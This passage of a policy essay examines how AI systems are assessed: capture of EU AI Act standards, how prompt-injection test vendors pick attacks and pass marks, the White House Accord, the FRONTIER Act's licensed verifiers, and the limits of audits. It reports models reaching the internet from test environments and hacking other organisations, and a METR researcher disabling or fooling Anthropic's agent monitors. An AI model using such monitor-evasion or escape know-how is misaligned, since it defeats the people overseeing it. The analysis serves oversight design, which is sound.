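Inspection depends least on visible failures, because inspectors also review the audit files of healthy companies. The Gujarat experiment had the same advantage, since the engineering colleges retested chimneys whether or not anyone had complained. But outsiders can see very little of how the PCAOB reaches its findings, so investors cannot check whether the Big Four earned their 8%. By contrast, anyone can look up the certificates that led to WoSign's removal.

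## Can the standard itself be captured, even when it is open?

Even a strict assessor can only hold a company to what the standard requires, and at Heartland the payment card standard had a gap. A company that wants to avoid a costly safeguard can try to influence the standard instead of the assessor. This kind of capture is hard to prove because the companies that want to avoid a safeguard are often the ones that know most about the subject.

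The best-documented case in AI comes from the European Union. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. Private standards bodies are writing the technical details. The Act deals with general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train, through a separate code of practice.

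### How a private text gains legal force

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and Ireland's NSAI. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts each standard and opens it to public comment, and the national bodies then vote on it.

The European Commission reviews the finished text and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. From then on, a company that follows this "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Most providers of high-risk systems can assess themselves, so there is often no outside assessor to make up for a weak standard.

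### Who can afford to sit on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, identified 143 of them by searching LinkedIn and other online sources. It found that 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of those identified. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

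Experts usually join through a national body, which charges a membership fee. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and those bodies cast the votes. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations. One anonymous expert described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then discovering that they all had the same line manager.

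But the committee's own March 2025 survey showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry. Both counts could be roughly right. If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample called themselves independents, the companies' share would be 38%. Outsiders cannot settle this, because consultants do not have to disclose their clients and the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

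The number of members may matter less than who has time to do the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard setting for years, said drafting often starts from an empty page, so a company that brings its existing internal policy can shape the draft around it. The company then has little to change when the standard comes out.

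The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards, including AI. They have no vote but still have influence. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the consumer group ANEC helped with the first finished standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

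The Commission's main reply to the criticism is that the work needs people who understand how companies build AI, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejects using its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules for this work, because they would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider. This is a good argument against banning industry experts, but not for keeping their employers secret. The committee could publish each member's employer and each consultant's clients without losing any expertise.

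Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). It accepted that the Commission reviews the standards in substance, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

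### Requirements for a process instead of a result

A standard for hiring software could require a company to measure bias, record the result and respond to it. It could instead require that women's impact ratio, the measure used in New York City, never fall below 0.8. A company that measures a ratio of 0.6 and writes an improvement plan might pass the first version but would fail the second.

Companies have a reason to prefer the first version. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants favoured best practice over enforceable requirements, and that process-based standards make outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak warned that a company could follow every step for dealing with bias and still cause harm.

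But a process requirement is not always a sign of capture. In a newsletter on the delays, Adam Leon Smith points out that the Act asks for standards in areas with no existing state of the art, so a committee may not know which threshold to set. A single threshold could also suit one use of AI and be useless for another.

The critics' objections are also in tension with each other. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation objects to private organisations making decisions about fundamental rights. The committee makes such a decision if it sets a maximum level of bias, but if it requires only a process, each company decides instead. Legislators could set the level themselves, but they mostly chose not to in the AI Act.

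The first finished standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures a provider uses to govern its AI from design to maintenance. It is a process standard because the Act itself requires such a system. The later standards on accuracy and cybersecurity will be better evidence of whether JTC 21 is willing to require results.

### A choice of standards

A company can avoid a demanding standard if it can get credit for following an easier one. According to an expert who sat on both the European committee, JTC 21, and the international one, American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the Act. The Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor on this item.

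The Commission concluded that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's lending software wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants a year and almost none of them complain, the bank may see only a minor risk to itself, even though the applicants are seriously harmed.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's requirements for quality management. The push for the international standard failed mainly because a public body decides which standards count under the Act.

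Elsewhere a developer has more choice. It can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, submit an agent for AIUC-1 or announce that it follows NIST's framework. Under some American proposals, it could also choose a private verifier that proposes its own metrics. Lerner and Tirole's model suggests that customers will give less weight to an easy standard, but only if they know it is easy.

#### What the delay cost

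The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on the quality management standard for more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but they offered no proof. Smith gives more innocent reasons for the delay, including a tight timetable and the need for consensus on one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

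*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and its preamble cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment moved the main deadline for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for some duties to August 2028. If unfinished standards can postpone a law, a company that dislikes the law has less reason to help finish them.

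In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). A small group works faster, but a company trying to weaken a draft also has fewer people to persuade.

EN 18286 came out in July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first standards in a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

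### When the standard becomes a legal shield

The presumption of conformity gives companies certainty, which is its purpose. A small firm that follows EN 18286 does not have to guess what a regulator will accept as a quality management system. But the presumption can also discourage companies from doing more than the standard requires. Suppose a company spends €100,000 on meeting the standard and could find more faults by spending another €50,000 on tests it does not require. The extra tests might protect the company's customers, but they would not improve its legal position on the requirements the standard covers.

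Passing an assessment did not protect Heartland from the card brands' demands. But a company that had followed a harmonised standard would be in a much stronger position with a European regulator, even if the standard had missed an important safeguard. Companies therefore have more reason to lobby over a standard with legal force than over a voluntary one. Bogen and colleagues warn in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

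Following EN 18286 gives a company limited protection, because the standard covers only quality management and the company can still break the EU AI Act's other rules. National governments and the European Parliament can also object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it. Objecting works only if somebody notices a gap in the standard and is willing to reopen the text.

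### The right to read the rules

If following a standard has legal consequences, people need to be able to read it. A job applicant who thinks that hiring software treated them unfairly can read the AI Act for free, but the details of what the company should have done may be in a standard that costs money.

In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog (2024)). On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that this creates an overriding public interest in disclosing them. *Is it really all about the money* (Kanevskaia) interprets the ruling to mean that such standards should be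 available free of charge.

The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, but argues that this applies only after the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The Journal published the reference for EN 18286 in October 2026, so the applicant should now be able to get that standard. The court did not decide whether the public has a right to drafts, minutes and lists of participants, as the Ombudsman noted in a letter to the Commission in April 2026 (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

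The ruling therefore opens the finished text to the public but not the drafting process. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, though they may not know whose proposals they are commenting on. Free access could also make capture slightly easier. Standards bodies earn money by selling their texts, and if they lose that income they may depend more on membership fees, which large companies can most easily afford.

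### Open controls and closed tests

Free access helps only if the published text contains the real requirement. Suppose a free standard requires an AI agent to "resist prompt injection" but doesn't specify which attacks to try or how many may succeed. A testing vendor then chooses the attacks and the pass mark, and if it keeps both secret, it in effect writes the standard. AIUC-1 has this weakness to the extent that AIUC does not publish its attacks and pass marks.

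Two honest vendors can reach opposite verdicts on the same agent. Imagine a customer-service agent that chats with customers and reads the documents they upload. Attacks typed into the chat succeed 1% of the time, and attacks hidden in documents succeed 10% of the time. Each vendor sends 1,000 attacks (all figures are invented):

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks typed into the chat | 900 | 400 |
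| Attacks hidden in documents | 100 | 600 |
| Expected number of successful attacks | 19 | 64 |
| Success rate | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest rate allowed | 3% | 5% |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

Vendor A has the stricter pass mark, yet it passes the agent. Swapping the pass marks would not change either verdict, because the difference comes from each vendor's mix of attacks. Both mixes are defensible: Vendor A might argue that most attackers will type into the chat, and Vendor B might argue that a determined attacker will find the weakest route. A developer that knows about both results will hire Vendor A, and Vendor B may have to make its test easier to stay in business.

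The vendors must also choose how many attempts to allow for each hidden attack. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, the attack's success rate is 10% with one attempt and about 65% with ten. They must also decide whether the agent has failed when it starts to follow a hidden instruction, or only when it gives away data.

Soder and Oueslati (2025) similarly argue in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that assessors have great discretion over how they test general-purpose models, which gives a developer that tests its own models room to bias the outcome. They propose requiring outside assessors, accredited and overseen by the EU's AI Office. But an outside assessor has the same discretion, and the client-pays model gives it a reason to use that discretion in the client's favour.

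#### The case for secrecy

Vendors have good reasons to keep their attacks private. If Vendor B published its 1,000 attacks, a developer could train the agent to refuse exactly those. The success rate on the published list might fall to almost zero, while newly written attacks still succeeded as often as before. This could even happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web and might pick up the list with it. Publication would also give criminals attacks to try on other agents.

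#### The case for reproducibility

If nobody can repeat a test, nobody can show that the vendor got it wrong. A researcher who easily tricks a certified agent cannot tell whether the vendor missed that kind of attack, tried it and got a different result, or saw it succeed and passed the agent anyway. Secrecy therefore makes a false pass less likely to be discovered. A vendor could also quietly drop the attacks that an important client keeps failing.

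Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, tests should be ones that others can reproduce, and wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A bare instruction to "resist prompt injection" would probably not satisfy the checklist.

#### Keeping the questions secret but not the exam

Only the exact attacks need to stay secret. A vendor could publish how many attacks of each kind it uses, how many attempts it allows, what counts as a success and where it sets the pass mark. In the example, customers would then see that Vendor A sent only 100 attacks through documents. Better still, the standard could fix these choices for every vendor, so that a client could not pick the vendor whose mix of attacks favours it.

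The vendor can keep its current attacks as a "held-out" set, which the developer has not seen, and publish them when it replaces them. If it also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing them before testing, anyone can later check that the set has not been altered. This would not show whether the vendor reported the results truthfully.

Held-out tests also become less effective with repeated use. A developer that sees which attacks succeeded in each quarterly retest can fix those faults and gradually learn what the rest of the set looks like. The vendor therefore has to keep writing new attacks, which costs money, and limit how much detail it gives the developer about each failure, even though the developer needs some detail to fix a real weakness.

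A scheme owner could send the same version of an agent to three laboratories and compare their results, which can reveal problems without making any attacks public. In the example, chance alone would rarely move either vendor's success rate by more than two percentage points, so a gap of 4.5 points between laboratories would show that their tests differed. The laboratories could then examine each other's attacks confidentially to find out why.

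Agreement between laboratories would be less informative, because they might all overlook the same kind of attack. A scheme owner could reduce this problem by planting known weaknesses in a test agent and counting how many each laboratory finds. AIUC would have to let an outside laboratory test the same agents to make such a comparison for AIUC-1.

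## What are frontier developers being asked to buy?

A testing vendor that chooses its own attacks and pass mark has much of the power of a standard setter. The main American pledges and bills for frontier developers leave these choices largely to the developer or its assessor, and the developer hires the firm that checks it. They differ more in who approves that firm, who reads its report and what legal benefit the developer gets from a good report. One is a short promise to President Trump, which six companies have begun to carry out. The most detailed is a 74-page bill that has not become law.

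### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the December announcements list under SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

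- **Internal controls:** the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team:** its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- **An external auditor or evaluator:** an independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

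The words about hacking are a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026) treats it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they will help write the criteria used to audit them.

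#### The December deadlines

On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

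The auditor therefore starts up to a month before the standards are ready. If a company asks its new auditor to help write them, the auditor will later review its own work. The statement also describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which could mean watching the models themselves, whereas the Accord describes an assessment of the company's controls. A firm could be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other.

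The auditor has no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, then receive no findings for a year. The task force could do little about the delay because it has no statutory authority, according to Stan's (2026) *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. None of the six companies appears to have named its auditor by 6 December.

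#### Who counts as an auditor?

Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. For example, one could add a few days to its ISO/IEC 42001 audit while the other gave a team of specialists months of access to an unreleased model, and both could announce that they had hired an external auditor.

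Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and have their work independently reviewed. Schellman sells this kind of assessment, as the article discloses, and already holds accreditations that many rivals lack. Strict entry rules would therefore help its business. They could also shut out small research groups that know a lot about frontier models but have never sought accreditation. Desai acknowledges that skill in assurance alone does not qualify a firm to assess an AI system.

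Another auditor makes a similar request in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This argument serves auditors' interests, but price-cutting in the SOC 2 market gives some reason to believe it.

A good audit under the Accord brings no legal benefit. Falsely claiming to have had one might bring some legal risk, as TRUSTe's settlement with the FTC suggests. But according to Duball, Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

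The Accord's main advantage is speed. Six rival companies have agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, which no legislature has achieved. The audit reports also go to directors, who would find it hard to claim later that they had not been warned.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would make outside checks a federal requirement. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and it went to committee. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it. Duball reported in late September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

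The bill would put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and sorts them by size:

| Category | Revenue over the past three years | AI spending over the past three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit |
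| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit and a licensed IVO |

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up a category. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on research and sold almost nothing would face no outside check, though it would still have to report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training became much cheaper, a company could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion, and only Congress could extend the audits to that company.

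#### The yearly audit

A large developer would have to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It counts only incidents to which the model contributes in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

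The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these plans. Within those requirements, the developer would decide which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. Each year it would hire an outside firm to check whether it had kept to its plan. The firm would not need a licence, but it would need "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.

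The FRONTIER Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The first ban may not cover personal investments like Ben Mann's in AIUC, because Mann is a co-founder of Anthropic and not the developer itself. The developer can also still pay the auditor an ordinary fee, so the auditor could lose next year's contract if the developer dislikes the result. The bill doesn't limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, although even Gujarat's rules before reform made factories change auditors after three years.

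The auditor would be entitled to unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could require the auditor to read the records on the premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. These rules would protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor without the evidence it needs if someone later questions its work. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

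Breaking the plan would be illegal, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day. An auditor that found a serious departure from the plan would be giving the government evidence against its own client, so the client would have a strong reason to argue over the wording. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that promises to test every model for 30 days breaks the law if it tests one for 20, but an auditor will struggle to find a breach if the promise is only "appropriate testing", unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements are specific enough to rule out such vague promises.

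#### Independent verification organisations

Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO, a private assessor with a federal licence. The IVO would examine whether the developer's plan and safeguards are good enough, while the yearly auditor checks only whether the developer followed the plan. The IVO would also assess models the company uses internally but has not released, which the certificates on sale today mostly leave out.

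Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, explain how it would keep them up to date, and list its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The idea is that government sets the goal and private firms compete to find good ways of measuring progress towards it. If officials wrote a test into regulation instead, developers might learn to pass it within months.

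But competition between methods allows assessor shopping. If one licensed IVO mainly reviews documents and another spends weeks trying to make the model misbehave, a developer with weak safeguards will probably choose the first. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and the scope for shopping would depend mostly on how demanding those requirements are.

The goal is also hard to measure. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Suppose everyone agrees that a model will bring benefits worth $200 billion and that the worst accident would cost $5 trillion (both figures are invented). The model is acceptable if the chance of the accident is below 4%. An IVO that estimates the chance at 1% should approve the model, and one that estimates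 it at 6% should not. Nobody can yet measure such a small probability well enough to show that either estimate is wrong, so it would be hard to tell whether an IVO that gave a low estimate was being lenient or just optimistic.

#### What happens to the IVO's report

The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A developer could still press for changes before the IVO finished a report, but it could not suppress the finished version the way issuers can suppress a bad rating in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model.

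The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the problems, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether those measures are adequate. The IVO may approve fixes the developer only intends to make, so a favourable opinion can be based partly on promises until the next report. If new information shows that an earlier finding no longer holds, the IVO must send a further report within seven days.

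The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, similar to the re-checks that the engineering colleges carried out in Gujarat. But the bill does not require these extra assessments, and an official with a small budget might rarely order them.

A bad report does not automatically stop a model from being released. The bill's penalties apply when a very large developer fails to hire an IVO, give it access or publish its findings, and later regulations would determine when the developer must fix a problem. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model or restrict its use, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The consequences of less serious findings would depend largely on publicity and on regulations that do not yet exist.

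The public would see a summary and a redacted report. The permitted reasons for redaction include protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term that could cover most of what the IVO examined. A customer might read that the safeguards against model theft were adequate but find their description blacked out. The Under Secretary or an attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad, but customers and researchers could not. Freedom-of-information requests could not be used to obtain the reports held by the government.

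#### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if:

- the IVO's plan turned out to be materially misleading
- the IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously weakened its work
- the IVO lost its independence from the industry
- new technology made its methods obsolete
- the IVO failed in its other duties under the law
- models it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk mitigation

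An IVO can escape the last of these if it reported the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to put bad news in writing. It may also give it a reason to list every weakness it can think of, and the important recommendations could be hard to find in a report with 300 of them.

Revocation would be a serious threat, because an IVO without a licence could no longer do this work for anyone. Whether the threat is enough depends on how many clients the IVO has, and few companies meet the threshold for very large developers. Under the honesty condition, an IVO with three equally profitable clients stays strict for financial reasons only if the chance of losing its licence is at least one in three.

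The threat of revocation also becomes less credible when IVOs are scarce. If only two had licences, revoking one could leave half the developers without an assessor. The Pentagon gave a shortage of assessors as one reason for suspending its own outside assessments. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which would at least give Congress early warning.

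The developer must "retain" the IVO, which presumably means paying it. The bill bans result-based payment only in its rules for the yearly audit. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, which must cover funding sources and independence from the industry. An IVO whose whole income comes from three AI developers would find it hard to show that it is independent.

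#### Who can sue

The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it assessed. Someone who was seriously injured, or the family of someone who died, could still sue for wilful misconduct, but would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

The practical case for this immunity is that a firm of 40 specialists could not pay for a disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover one, so without protection there might be no applicants. But the immunity leaves an IVO with little to lose except its licence. Merrick Bank, by contrast, could sue Savvis over the CardSystems assessment. Lawsuits also lead to the disclosure of working papers, and the bill would delay that stage until a judge had considered any early request to dismiss the case.

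Developers get no such protection. A favourable report would help a developer show a jury that it had met its duties, but nothing in the bill makes the report a defence. This probably reduces the pressure on the IVO to issue a favourable report, because the report is worth less to the developer than one that blocked lawsuits.

#### How long it would take

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary's regulations would be due in late August. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their plan and hire their first yearly auditor, who is supposed to check it. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable IVO licence to hire an IVO. If that licence came on 1 January 2028, they would have until January 2029, and the IVO's first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

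### The states

California and New York require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires yearly independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. Because the audit is compulsory, its main legal value to a developer is compliance with the law.

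The FRONTIER Act could block the Illinois audits before they begin. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Courts would have to decide whether "new" covers a duty that Illinois enacted before the federal law. A single federal rule would spare developers from repeating similar audits for different states. But if Congress overrode the state audits and the federal regulations came late, developers might temporarily face no compulsory audits.

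Connecticut has chosen a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia is studying the idea. A pilot can show whether qualified firms apply, what they charge and whether developers give them the access they need. It will produce few verdicts to compare, so it is unlikely to show whether the firms are strict unless Connecticut pays a second team to repeat some of their work.

California's SB 813, which failed, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers extra protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Supporters of such an arrangement can argue that a voluntary scheme needs an incentive, because developers with weak safeguards would otherwise stay away.

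Legal protection makes a pass worth much more to a developer than the assessor's fee. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $300 million, a certificate would halve that, and the assessor might charge $5 million. The certificate is worth $150 million to the developer, which could offer a lenient assessor a great deal of other business and still save money. A false pass would also make it harder for people injured by the model to win compensation, even though they had no part in choosing the check.

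### A bill drafted by a developer

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block a model first and defend the decision in court later. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

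Wariness is reasonable when a company proposes the rules for its own assessors, for the same reasons as when companies draft technical standards. Yet doing without licences would let small research groups start work without waiting for an official to approve their methods, and a hostile administration could not punish an assessor by withdrawing its licence. The disadvantage is that only the developers, as the assessors' customers, could remove a careless assessor from the market. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

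### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet those duties. Its safety chapter requires independent external evaluators to test such models alongside the developer's own staff, but these evaluators do not certify the company.

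A developer can go without external evaluators if it shows that the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception accounts for a real shortage of evaluators, but it also benefits a developer whose terms deter good ones. The Code limits this benefit by requiring the developer to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

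No public body approves the evaluators, and the developer judges whether they are qualified. Soder and Oueslati's proposal would change this by having the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, oversee accredited assessors. The Office already receives the developer's report on each model, including the external evaluators' findings, but outsiders may see only a summary.

The Code gives providers a modest legal benefit. Until harmonised standards for these models exist, a provider can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, has to show compliance another way. The benefit depends on following the whole Code, so a good external evaluation does not protect a developer that neglects the rest.

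The table compares the four arrangements that specify most about who does what.

| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | Each company, with joint standards to follow | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | The IVO, in a plan the Under Secretary approves | The developer and its evaluators, within the Code's terms |
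| Who picks the assessor | The company | The developer | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The developer |
| Who pays | The company | The developer | The developer, presumably | The developer, usually |
| Who approves the assessor | Nobody | Nobody | The Under Secretary | Nobody |
| Who sees the report | The board committee | Federal officials and participating states; the public sees a redacted copy | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time; the public sees a redacted copy | The AI Office; the public may see a summary |
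| Legal benefit of a pass | None | Evidence that the developer followed its plan, as the law would require | Evidence of adequate safeguards, but no shield against lawsuits | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Not law | Not law | In use by companies that signed |

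## Can a paid assessor verify what a frontier developer claims?

The auditor that a developer hires under the White House Accord could check whether the company follows its own safety plan, whether its safeguards work, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Accountants and certifiers already know how to check that a company follows a plan. Testing a safeguard takes more access and skill. Nobody has a settled way to measure the remaining risk, although that is probably what the public most wants to know.

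### Plans, safeguards and remaining risk

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of SaferAI, assessed them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. They wanted to know what the frameworks commit each company to do, because new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. An auditor can easily check a firm commitment, for example by comparing the date of a promised test with the date staff got access to the model.

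A company can also change its plan between audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to two thresholds in the company's framework, one for AI that automates AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. An auditor could truthfully report that a company kept to its plan two years in a row even if the company had loosened the plan in between, so readers need to know which version the auditor used.

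A safeguard can fail because it is weak or because it isn't running. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not run on chats with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Attacking the public product would not have revealed this, so an auditor would have had to list every route to the model and check each one. Anthropic held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout. The certifier may have had no reason to look at contractor chats, but a customer who took the certificate as evidence that the filters were running everywhere would have been wrong.

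Testing whether a safeguard is strong enough can require expert interpretation as well as inside access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, sent a researcher into Anthropic for three weeks in early 2026 to attack the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But according to METR (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, presumably because a model does much of its planning in text that a monitor can read.

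The remaining risk is as hard to estimate here as under the FRONTIER Act's test. Even with a good estimate, somebody must decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and skill in testing does not qualify an assessor to make that decision for everyone else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather outsiders investigated open questions and published their evidence than certified such claims.

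### How much an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in how much the auditor can see and how much it must take on the company's word.

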